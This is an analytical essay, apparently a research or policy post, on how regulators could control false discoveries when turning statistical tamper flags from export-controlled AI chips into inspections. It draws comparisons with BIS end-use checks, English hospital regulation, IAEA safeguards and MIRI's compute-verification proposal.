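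The top-down method compares the site p-values with 0.033, 0.067 and 0.1, and selects A and B. It then tests the chips at each of those sites at 10% × 2/3, or 6.7%, which gives limits of 0.017, 0.033, 0.05 and 0.067. It selects all four chips at A and one at B.

The p-filter drops site C because its p-value of 0.16 is above 0.1. Five suspicious chips remain, which allows a chip limit of at most 0.042. A's fourth chip, at 0.045, is above that limit, so the list shrinks to four. BH had flagged this chip only because the false flag at C raised the limit. The top-down method keeps it because a site with many flags gets its own higher limit.

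### What the two methods guarantee, and what they cost

The p-filter limits the false share of all flagged chips and, separately, the false share of flagged sites. The top-down method limits the average false share per selected site, which can be very different from the false share of all flagged chips. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected groups. Thirty-six groups have one finding each, all correct, and the other four have ten findings each, half of them wrong. The average false share per group is 5%, but 26% of all the findings are wrong. A regulator who worries about wasted visits would care more about the 5%, and one who disables flagged chips would care more about the 26%.

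Both grouped methods are worse than BH at finding a lone tampered chip. Suppose 1,000 chips are tampered at one site and a single chip at another. BH has a 76% chance of flagging the single chip, because the tampered chips at the first site loosen the cut-off for every chip. Under either grouped method, the second site must first be selected on its own evidence, which here requires its smallest p-value to be about 2 in 100 million or less. This reduces the chance of flagging the chip to 31%. That loss is not worth accepting under an export rule, but it would hardly matter under a rule about large training runs.

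When real effects are scattered, testing down a tree can lose many discoveries at the top level. Bogomolov and colleagues tested 305,820 genetic variants for effects on gene activity in 44 human tissues. Applying BH to all the p-values together linked about 86,000 variants to at least one gene, while TreeBH linked about 45,000. But TreeBH found effects in an average of 5.4 tissues per reported variant-gene pair, compared with 3.5 for BH. The true effects in these data are unknown, but effects shared across tissues are biologically plausible.

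Both methods work under the positive dependence (PRDS) that BH allows. For the top-down method, Benjamini and Bogomolov proved the result for independent groups and for p-values that are PRDS as a whole, when the tester uses BH or Bonferroni inside the groups. TreeBH has a similar guarantee at every level if the chip p-values are PRDS, the tester uses Simes's method, and all levels have the same target. For arbitrary dependence, Bogomolov and colleagues provide a stricter version, though they doubt that many applications need it. It would divide the chip-level target in the illustrative fleet by about 16.7, the same factor as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

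The p-filter's groups don't have to nest, which matters a lot for governed chips. A tester could use sites as one layer and firmware versions as another, even though each version runs at many sites. Barber and Ramdas simulated a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns with real effects in two blocks and along a diagonal. BH flagged too many empty rows and columns. A top-down method that grouped by row controlled errors among rows but not among columns, while the p-filter controlled both. BH was much better at finding the isolated effects on the diagonal. Adding a layer to the p-filter can only remove flags, so a regulator should add one only if someone will act on its groups.

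*Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from the structure of the hypotheses. To switch between hierarchies, networks and continuous spaces, a user changes only the function that describes how closely related two hypotheses are. The algorithm can also make predictions where there are no measurements, which could help a regulator choose where to measure next. It would still need to learn that a coolant leak can make a group of racks look suspicious.

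### A budget for errors over time

Each day's tests form a new family. Suppose inspectors find and remove all 1,000 tampered chips in the first few weeks, and nobody tampers again. In the second year, BH at 10% would still flag something on about 37 days, and every flag would be false.

Online FDR control limits the false share over the whole sequence of tests, without knowing how many there will be. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, describe it as an account of "alpha-wealth". Each test costs something, and each discovery earns something back. If the tester runs test *t* with a p-value limit of α_t, the sum of all the limits so far is at least the expected number of false flags so far. LORD, the best-known method, keeps

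(sum of all limits so far) / (number of flags so far, or 1 if there are none) ≤ *q*.

With *q* = 10%, LORD++, the version of LORD by Ramdas and colleagues, typically starts with an error budget of 5 percentage points. The first flag adds 5 points and each later flag adds 10. LORD divides each of these amounts among all future tests. With the default settings, the next test gets the largest share, about 5% of the amount.

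If no test raises a flag, the limit keeps shrinking. The table shows LORD++ with default settings, running one test a day at one site. The site's score averages 0 without tampering and 4 with it.

| Day, with no flags so far | p-value limit | Score needed | Chance of catching tampering that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 2.8 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.000065 | 3.8 | 57% |
| 365 | 0.0000051 | 4.4 | 34% |
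| 3,650 | 0.00000046 | 4.9 | 18% |

Ramdas and colleagues call the end of this process "alpha-death". It is worst for the fleet a regulator hopes to have, where nobody tampers for years. A first flag on day 365 would bring the next day's limit back to 0.0025, even if the flag was false.

Feeding in chip readings one at a time would be far worse. After a year of daily tests on 10 million chips with no flags, the limit would be about 2 in 10 trillion, which corresponds to a score of about 7.3. Some online methods instead treat each day's readings as a batch, which makes more sense.

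SAFFRON, another online method, tries to conserve the error budget by deducting from it only for tests with large p-values. If the tester sets its parameter to one half, a test with a p-value of 0.5 or less uses none of the budget, and any other test uses twice the usual amount. Tests on honest chips use the same amount on average as before, while tests on tampered chips nearly always use none. This helps only when real effects are common. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, found that SAFFRON's slight improvement over LORD typically appeared when more than half of the null hypotheses were false. In a fleet with one tampered chip in 10,000, it would do about as well as LORD.

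The account can also grow too large. A round that found 757 tampered chips would add enough to the account to allow about 75 false flags, which the tester could raise months later when nothing was wrong. Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking". An attacker could deliberately let a batch of obviously tampered chips be caught, hoping that the later false flags would hide something more important.

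### Faults that come back every day

A persistent benign fault is a problem for all of these methods. LORD and SAFFRON assume that an honest chip's p-value remains valid given past results. A permanently drifted sensor violates this assumption, because a tiny p-value yesterday predicts another today. A tester who counted each day's flag as a discovery would record 365 false discoveries a year from one bad sensor, and LORD would increase the testing budget after each one.

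Counting repeated true flags is a mistake too. If the regulator left the 757 tampered chips in place and counted them again every day, the growing number of discoveries would permit more and more false flags among the other chips. It would be better to count each flagged chip once and leave it out of later rounds until somebody has explained the signal. The chip could return with a new reference reading after a repair, or after an inspector has confirmed that the drift is harmless. Its null hypothesis would then be that nobody has tampered with it since the inspection. An operator could exploit this by passing off tampering as drift, so the new reference should come from the inspector's own measurement.

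### Letting old results fade

For long-running monitoring, Ramdas and colleagues proposed a false discovery rate with fading memory. Each past flag counts a little less every day, so an old flag has little effect on current tests. In their version, however, the limits still shrink to almost nothing after a long quiet period, and the tester has to pause until the effect of earlier tests has faded. Rebjock and colleagues object that a paused system would ignore even overwhelming evidence, and that nothing guarantees the error rate after the restart.

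Their own version keeps the limit above a fixed floor. It discounts past limits by a factor δ per test and adds a small constant to the number of flags. With *q* = 10%, δ = 0.99 and a constant of 1, a steady limit of 0.001 always satisfies the rule, because the discounted total of past limits is never more than 0.001/(1 − 0.99), or 0.1. In the one-site example, the tester would then have an 82% chance of catching tampering on any day, even after ten quiet years, but would falsely flag an honest site about once in 2.7 years. A regulator that applied the rule separately to each of the 100 sites would get about 37 false site flags a year.

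The method meets its target only because the added constant makes the false share 50% when a lone flag is false, instead of the ordinary 100%. Some concession of this kind is unavoidable. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* reviews the related problem of detecting when any of many data streams changes.

According to that 2026 review, limiting the false discovery rate regardless of when changes occur is a stricter requirement than the usual one, a minimum average time before a false alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains why. If the average time before a false alarm is finite, a fleet in which nobody ever tampers will certainly have an alarm one day, and every flag that day will be false. No monitor can therefore both stay sensitive forever and keep the ordinary false discovery rate low forever. Staying sensitive seems the better choice as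 long as a flag only leads to an inspection.

### E-values

The methods so far need p-values and some assumption about how they depend on each other. E-values need weaker assumptions. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff from a 1-dollar bet that the chip is dishonest, at odds that don't favor the bettor if the chip is honest. A payoff of 1,000 dollars is strong evidence of dishonesty, because an honest chip has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an e-value that high.

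In the illustrative fleet, the natural e-value for a chip with score *x* is the likelihood ratio, e^(5*x* − 12.5). This is how many times more likely a tampered chip is to produce that score than an honest one. A score of 2.5 gives an e-value of 1, and a score of 5 gives about 268,000.

The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on correlations. A tester can therefore average the e-values of a rack's 72 chips to get an e-value for the rack, without estimating how correlated the chips' results are. P-values can't be averaged without a correction.

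*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) turned this into a version of BH called e-BH. It sorts the *N* e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last rank *k* at which the e-value is at least *N*/(*kq*), and flags every chip up to that rank. With ten chips and *q* = 10%, the limits are 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 and so on. If the largest e-values are 400, 60, 30, 28 and 3, the fourth is the last to reach its limit, so e-BH flags four chips.

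The proof that e-BH keeps the FDR at or below *q* needs no assumption about how the e-values depend on each other. If e-BH flags *R* chips, each of them has an e-value *e* of at least *N*/(*qR*), so 1/*R* is at most *qe*/*N*. Each false flag adds 1/*R* to the share of flags that are false, so that share is at most *q*/*N* times the sum of the honest chips' e-values. The average of that sum is at most the number of honest chips, so the FDR is at most *q*.

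The cost is power. At *q* = 10% in the illustrative fleet, a chip needs a score of about 4.93 to be flagged:

| Method | Dependence it allows | Tampered chips found | Honest chips flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BH | Independent or PRDS | 757 | 84 |
| e-BH, boosted for PRDS | PRDS | 747 | 74 |
| e-BH | Any | 529 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | about 500 | 3 |

The counts of honest chips assume independent errors. "Boosted" refers to an optional step in which the tester multiplies the e-values by a factor that depends on their distribution and on how they are related. Under PRDS the factor here is about 13, which recovers nearly all the lost power, but a tester who is sure of PRDS could use BH instead. Without assuming PRDS, the factor is about 1.02.

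The e-values have to come from a reasonable model of tampering. Wang and Ramdas also give formulas that convert any p-value into an e-value, such as 1/√*p* − 1, but with that conversion e-BH would flag almost nothing in the illustrative fleet. A likelihood ratio built for a shift of 5 stays valid if the attacker's method shifts scores by only 3, though it detects fewer tampered chips.

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) aims to increase the power of e-BH while keeping its guarantee. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes an alternative called eBH+, whose guarantee also holds under any dependence. *A generalized e-value feature detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions* (2024) uses e-values to control the false discovery rate in several layers at once, as the p-filter does with p-values, and lets the tester use a different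 detection method in each layer.

Averaging e-values works well for judging sites. If ten chips at each of the 100 sites are tampered, e-BH at 10% on the site averages flags each site more than 99% of the time. The sum of a site's scores would almost never reveal the tampering. The average behaves like a test on the highest score, because one chip with a very large e-value dominates it.

Even when any dependence between chips is allowed, each honest chip's e-value must still average at most 1, including days when the chip has a fault. If a cooling problem gave an honest chip a score of 5 on one day in 2,000, its e-value would average about 135. Wang and Ramdas show that such errors raise the FDR bound in proportion, so a 10% bound would become meaningless. With e-values, the tester doesn't need to know how faults spread between chips, but still needs to know how often they happen and how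 extreme the readings are.

### E-values from day to day

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, combine e-values with an error budget. Each test uses an amount of the budget equal to its limit divided by one more than the number of flags so far, and the total used can never exceed *q*. Flags reduce the amount that later tests use, but they never add to the budget. Zhang and colleagues explain that if e-values are strongly correlated, one false flag makes another likely, so nobody can determine how much a flag should add.

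One of their methods, e-LORD, uses a share of the remaining budget on each test. If a tester with *q* = 10% ran one test a day and always used 1/365 of the remainder, the first test would need an e-value of 3,650 to raise a flag. After a year with no flags, a test would need about 9,900, and after three years 95% of the budget would be gone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also offer versions with fading memory.

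These methods still require each e-value to be valid given the earlier decisions, a condition that a persistent fault violates. An older method, e-LOND, works under any dependence, but it sets its limits from a fixed declining schedule and loses a lot of power.

E-values are most useful for detecting slow, subtle tampering. If each day's e-value is valid given the past, the tester can multiply them together. Suppose an attacker raises a chip's score by 1, too little for BH to detect in a single round. The daily e-value e^(*x* − 0.5) typically multiplies the running product by about 1.65 a day, so after about 37 days the product typically passes 100 million, enough for e-BH to flag that chip alone among 10 million.

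The product would also shrink every day before the tampering began, and after a year it would be too small to recover in any reasonable time. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* uses "e-detectors" to avoid this. In effect, an e-detector opens a new bet every day and adds up the payoffs, so the bet opened on the day the tampering started still grows at full speed. Because every day adds another dollar, the sum can average more than 1 on an honest chip, and the tester has to raise the limit to match the length of the watch.

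The daily product for an honest chip whose sensor has drifted upward by 1 would also pass 100 million after about 37 days. The product therefore needs regular recalibration against independent measurements, at intervals much shorter than five weeks. Otherwise, most of the chips it flags will be honest ones with aging sensors.

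## How should flags be turned into inspections?

American export law already requires exporters to inquire when they notice a "red flag", such as an order that doesn't match the buyer's stated needs (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). A red flag doesn't prove that the buyer is a smuggler, but the exporter can't deliberately avoid finding out.

Flags from governed chips could work the same way. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, 91% of the chips flagged in one round of the illustrative fleet are honest, so a flag justifies a closer look but not a penalty. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar layered system, in which delay-based location checks would run continuously and inspectors would visit only for high-risk exports or when something looked wrong.

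### A second test

The cheapest way to check flagged chips further is to test them again. The first test flags about 10,000 honest chips and 970 tampered ones. If the regulator gives all of them a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, about 10 honest chips and 945 tampered ones will fail both tests, so about 1% of the chips on the final list will be honest.

A single test strict enough to flag only 10 honest chips would have found about 600 tampered ones. The second test finds 345 more because it adds new information, and it takes about 11,000 extra readings instead of 10 million.

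A second test removes fewer false flags if some benign faults fail both tests. If 5% of the 10,000 false flags come from such faults, those 500 chips all stay on the list. About 10 of the other 9,500 also stay, for a total of about 510 false flags.

| Share of false flags whose fault also fails the second test | False flags left | False share of the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 110 | 10% |
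| 5% | 510 | 35% |
| 20% | 2,010 | 68% |

Making the second test a thousand times stricter would barely help, since the 5% case would still leave 500 false flags. A third test with the same weakness would not remove them either.

So the second test has to measure something that tampering would change and the suspected fault would not. For each kind of tamper signal, the obvious retest usually fails this requirement:

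| Signal | Possible innocent cause | Retest likely to fail again | Better second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attestation | A faulty firmware build | Attest again with the same build | Compare the fingerprint with other operators' chips on that build |
| Missed check-in | A dead network card | Wait for the next check-in | Ask to see the chip on live video |
| Shifted enclosure reading | Heat | Read the sensor again under the same load | Examine the enclosure, or read the sensor when the rack is cool |
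| Late location reply | A roundabout network route | Ping again over the same route | Ping over a different route |

Simple repetition does work for temporary faults, such as a congested network.

Researchers are developing new measurements that could serve as second tests. Location checks normally rely on a cryptographic key stored on the chip, which an attacker with physical access might extract. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing a GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. A chip whose key storage had failed could still prove its identity, and a stolen key used in another machine would not pass. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but the tests were too small to establish an error rate anywhere near 1 in 1,000.

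A second test can also pass a chip that has been tampered with. Attestation, for example, would pass a chip whose secret key somebody had copied. If the second test would catch only 30% of the suspected kind of tampering, a pass lowers the odds of tampering by at most 30%. The regulator should close the case only if the second test would almost certainly have caught the suspected tampering.

### How many visits can a regulator waste?

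The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, already visits foreign buyers to check where American goods went. It completed 1,840 of these "end-use checks" in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, so far fewer are available for AI chips.

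If BIS used all 1,840 checks on flagged chips, with one chip per check, it would waste about 184 of them at *q* = 10% and 920 at *q* = 50%. But *q* also changes how many chips are flagged. The next table applies BH to one round of the illustrative fleet, assuming independent errors.

| *q* | Visits | Tampered chips found | Visits wasted | Share of BIS's yearly checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
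| 10% | 841 | 757 | 84 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,019 | 815 | 204 | 55% |
| 50% | 1,790 | 895 | 895 | 97% |

Raising *q* from 10% to 50% adds 949 visits and finds 138 more tampered chips, or about one for every seven extra visits. The last chip on the 50% list has only about a 1 in 20 chance of having been tampered with, so visiting it makes sense only if finding a tampered chip is worth about 20 visits.

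The right *q* depends on what a flag triggers. An automatic second reading takes almost no effort, so a list that is 91% false is good enough. Flying an inspector to another country calls for a *q* closer to 10%, and revoking a license calls for confirmed evidence rather than a flag.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that would cost more than a second reading but less than a visit. BIS would name a chip by serial number, and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. They propose choosing chips at random, but a regulator could also ask for flagged ones. They argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centers already replace broken GPUs. The Delta supercomputer replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year, and at that rate the illustrative fleet would replace 45,000 chips a year. But embassies would need secure storage and trained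 staff, and inspecting a shipped chip would not show whether anyone had opened the rack it came from.

When visits are very scarce, *q* doesn't affect which chips are inspected. A regulator that could make only 500 visits would inspect the 500 chips with the highest scores, and only about three of them would be honest. It could estimate the share of false flags from the lowest of those scores.

That conclusion holds only for random noise. Ordinary hardware failures would cause an estimated 600 to 900 missed check-ins a day across the illustrative fleet, or 220,000 to 330,000 a year. That is 120 to 180 times the number of end-use checks BIS makes each year. Even if BIS used all its end-use checks on chips, remote checks would have to explain more than 99% of the missed check-ins before inspectors traveled.

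### What existing inspections find

Inspectors already accept that most visits find nothing wrong. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus over two years. Inspectors rated 544 of them favorable, 94 unverified and 38 (5.6%) unfavorable, meaning they found signs of a violation. In Blue Lantern, the State Department's similar program for weapons exports, less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

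By that standard, a list of chips at *q* = 50% would be excellent. The comparison is loose, because a favorable check isn't quite the same as a false alarm. BIS specialists choose their targets by judgment, and some checks happen before anyone has done anything wrong. A check that finds nothing may also deter future smuggling.

A favorable inspection result can also be wrong. In 2026, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors by setting up non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

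Inspectors who only count racks and read stickers could mistake a site with dummy machines for a compliant one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only for screening, then confirming with a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. The inspector should choose which machines to switch on, because an operator could avoid every dummy. If one machine in ten is a dummy, switching on 29 at random gives a 95% chance of picking at least one.

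Inspectors rated 94 checks unverified, a rating they use when, for instance, the buyer refuses to cooperate, denies access or can't be located. An operator with something to hide would much prefer this rating to an unfavorable one. BIS rules require staff to put the parties to unverified checks on an internal watch list, but auditors found that 15 entities had never been added and 19 were added only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had produced no investigative lead, though the rules require one.

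Another report by the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS managers had not made sure that some open checks in China and Hong Kong had taken place. An agency with these problems would gain little from a longer list of flags. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened on exports to Russia or Belarus in the audited period, and cases generally take four to five years. The harm a false flag does to an honest operator depends heavily on how long it takes to resolve, so a regulator should count investigators as well as inspectors when it decides how many flags it can handle.

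### Pings or visits?

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of location checks. It covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes the delay-based checks that CSET calls ping-based. CSET judged whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

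CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips a ping-based system and physical inspections would each find, and at what cost. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. CSET recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate the leads it produces.

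The result is good evidence that visiting chips at random is an expensive way to find smuggled ones, but weaker evidence about the cost of a complete system. Feldgoise describes two outputs from the model, cost and the expected number of diverted chips detected. The number of honest chips flagged isn't one of them, though the cost figure could include some follow-up work. Running 10 million scenarios doesn't fill this gap, because they all use the same model with different inputs.

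False flags would be a bigger problem for pings than for visits, because an inspector standing next to a chip can usually settle the matter there, while a late ping still has to be investigated. If ping-based checks wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 compliant chips over a year, the illustrative fleet would need 1,000 follow-up visits, more than half of BIS's yearly total. Pings would probably still cost less than visits if video or a second route could clear most of these flags, but how much less would depend on the false alarm rate.

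Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings also work only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they can't reach a chip in a warehouse. A system that treated silence as suspicious from the day of export would flag every legitimate shipment waiting for installation. The regulator would need a separate deadline for first contact.

Diversion may be much more common than the 1-in-10,000 tampering rate in the illustrative fleet. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If a fleet of 10 million chips contained that many, the base rate would be 4.5%, and a test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 97% power would be wrong about only 2% or so of the chips it flagged. A regulator looking for diverted chips could therefore use a looser threshold than one looking for opened enclosures. CSET's goal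 of disrupting large smuggling rings also doesn't require finding every chip.

### Screening English hospitals

Healthcare regulators in England have used statistical signals to choose inspections for years. The Care Quality Commission oversees more than 30,000 providers of health and social care and must by law base its inspections on risk. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) proposes a common scale for the regulator's many indicators. Each indicator becomes a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between a hospital's result and the expected one. The regulator can then combine the Z-scores to choose hospitals for inspection, or follow them over time with sequential tests.

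Spiegelhalter and colleagues allow for "overdispersion", meaning that the Z-scores of ordinary hospitals spread more widely than chance predicts, for reasons such as differences between their patients. Among 150 hospital groups with nothing wrong, a threshold of 3 should flag 0.2 on average, but it flags about 10 if the real spread is twice as wide as expected. The simplest correction is to estimate the spread from the hospitals and divide the Z-scores by it, which is the same idea as Efron's empirical null.

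*Wisdom of patients* describes a later CQC tool, Quality and Risk Profiles, which combined hundreds of weighted Z-scores with coded comments to give each hospital group a risk score on each of 16 standards of care. The tool updated the scores nine times a year, which comes to 21,600 scores a year for the 150 acute and specialist hospital groups. Daily tests of the illustrative fleet would produce about 170,000 times as many results a year.

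*Accounting for failure* concludes that such systems have "consistently disappointed" and gives two reasons that matter for chips. The data arrived months late, and they described whole hospital groups, so good results in one place could hide problems in another. Governed chips would do better on both counts, since each chip can report individually and within seconds.

The comparison with hospitals fails in other ways. Hospitals with poor care don't usually tamper with their monitoring equipment, while an operator who tampers with a chip is trying to defeat the test. Quality of care is also a matter of degree, and inspectors can disagree about it, whereas it is a narrower question whether somebody has drilled through an enclosure.

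Unlike chip inspectors, hospital inspectors can eventually visit every site. By the time of *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, the CQC had completed its first full cycle of acute hospital inspections under a new model, so researchers could check the statistics against what inspectors saw. In the same way, *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the tool that followed the risk profiles. A regulator that visits only flagged chips can learn how many of its flags are false, but not what it missed.

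Inspectors could reserve some visits for unflagged chips chosen at random, although these would reveal only large failures. In the illustrative fleet, BH at 10% misses 243 tampered chips, about 1 in 41,000 of those it doesn't flag. If inspectors visited 200 random unflagged chips and found no tampering, the rule of three would give them about 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.5% of unflagged chips had been tampered with. That would still be useful, because a new attack that the sensors couldn't detect might affect far more than 1.5% of chips.

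### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and some of its equipment resembles what governed chips would need. It keeps its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and a newer system adds laser scanners that create a virtual fence around guarded items. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a similar combination would make remote video inspections harder to fake with AI-generated footage, because an attacker would have to deceive several independent sensors at once.

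The agency at first relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then moved to what it calls the state-level approach, in which inspectors use a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide how closely to verify it.

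A chip regulator can do something similar within BH. Before a round, it gives each chip a weight based on outside information, such as a customer with hidden owners or a shipping route known for smuggling. BH then divides each p-value by that chip's weight. For independent tests, the FDR guarantee still holds if the weights average 1 and the regulator sets them before seeing the readings. If one site in the illustrative fleet got a weight of 10 and the other 99 got about 0.91, the test would catch roughly 89% of tampered chips at the suspect site, up from 76%, and about 75% elsewhere. The suspect site would have about eight false flags per round instead of one.

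Regulators could also use weights to punish operators from unpopular countries. An honest operator with a weight of 10 gets ten times as many false flags as one with a weight of 1, so the regulator should be able to explain the weight and should remove it when the reason no longer applies.

Nuclear safeguards differ from chip monitoring in scale and in who is under inspection. The IAEA's few hundred inspectors monitor material that most of the world's governments have agreed to declare. Chips pass through resellers, move between buildings and become obsolete within a few years. Nuclear inspectors have to account for small quantities because a few kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb, but only some chip rules require accounting for small numbers of chips. Neither system can flag anything at an unreported site, which was the problem in Iraq.

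### When nobody can tell a fault from cheating

Some flags will remain unexplained after every simple check. MIRI's working paper on compute verification between rival states calls this the attribution problem. The paper proposes a system that records cryptographic fingerprints of the data entering and leaving AI servers, then reruns a random sample of the work to see whether the results match. A mismatch might mean that the operator cheated, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or that the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but if it excuses them all, a cheater can always blame a malfunction.

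The paper borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Excusing violations as technical faults reduces the expected loss. Suppose a violation has a 50% chance of detection and getting caught would lose the cheater ten times what they would gain. The expected loss is then five times the gain, so cheating becomes worthwhile if the verifier writes off more than 80% of the real violations it detects as technical faults.

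MIRI proposes that the parties test the system before deployment to learn what its typical false positives look like and where they come from. The parties would also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends by attributing a mismatch to either error or malice.

The paper sorts failed checks into three types. If the operator can't produce a record that matches its earlier fingerprint, the operator has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical problem, so this requires an investigation. If the two sides' own computers disagree about the result, nothing leaves the facility, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation. The paper doesn't cover what an investigation should involve, which it considers a partly political question.

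Treating a missing record as an outright failure is sensible, even though disks fail, because only the operator can prevent the loss by keeping more copies. The same rule would be unfair for a mismatch caused by a defective chip or a bad firmware build.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, argues that the problem is more technical than MIRI suggests. A cheater could keep its violations within the normal range of false alarms and let the verifier learn from those alarms to ignore anomalies. The commenter adds that the detector's false positive rate limits what any later procedure could attribute, whoever runs it.

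This is right if later steps only repeat the original test, but too pessimistic if they measure something new. After the first test in the illustrative fleet, the odds are about 10 to 1 that nobody tampered with a flagged chip. If a second, independent test also flags the chip, the odds become about 95 to 1 that somebody did. The first detector's false positive rate determines how many cases the procedure has to handle. Faults that can look like tampering at every step limit attribution.

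One way to build such a procedure is to escalate only when the previous step fails to explain the flag. The table continues the example in which 5% of false flags fail the second test. It also assumes that comparing chips explains four in five of the remaining faults and wrongly clears no tampered chips.

| Step | What the operator has to disclose | Honest chips still flagged | Tampered chips still flagged |
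| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | Routine signed readings | 10,000 | 970 |
| Second, different measurement | One more reading from each flagged chip | 510 | 945 |
| Comparison with similar chips elsewhere | Firmware versions, suppliers and repair dates | 100 | 945 |
| Site visit | Physical access to machines | To be settled on site | To be settled on site |

About 1,050 chips would need a visit, and 10% of the visits would be wasted. Operators would have to give inspectors physical access to only 1 in 100 of the compliant chips flagged at first, which matters to companies that worry about trade secrets. The four-in-five figure is invented, and whether the procedure works depends on it.

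Preventing innocent mismatches would help more than investigating them well. When a verifier reruns an AI workload, rounding by the chip can make the results differ slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly, at least when running a trained model. A critic of MIRI's proposal accepted this for running models but objected that training is much harder to reproduce, because each step depends on the one before and a verifier can't recheck a sample with little computation.

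MIRI's requirement that the procedure always end in a verdict of error or malice seems too demanding, because a random bit flip may leave no trace and some ordinary faults take weeks to resolve. The parties need to agree in advance on a third outcome, "unresolved", and on what follows from it. BIS's unverified rating is one such outcome, and the auditors' findings show how easily cases with that rating can be dropped. A fixed deadline and an automatic consequence, such as more frequent inspections, would make an unresolved outcome less attractive to a cheater.

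The parties could also limit the number of unresolved cases. MIRI proposes an agreed budget for faults in a verifier's device, since deliberate faults could leak information, and a similar budget could apply to operators. Suppose an honest operator with a million chips averages one unresolved mismatch a day, or 365 a year. If these are independent, the operator would exceed a budget of 425 a year, and be wrongly accused, about once in 1,000 years. But an operator with the same rate of innocent mismatches could add 27 deliberate violations a year with only about a 5% chance of exceeding the budget.

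Another LessWrong reader suspected that MIRI's fault budget could be gamed, and this calculation supports that. Faults that arrive in groups would make the problem worse, because a fair budget would have to be larger. Twenty-seven hidden violations would matter little under a rule about training runs that use thousands of chips, but under an export ban they would be 27 smuggled chips. An operator under an export ban should therefore have to account for each missing chip, with no fault budget.
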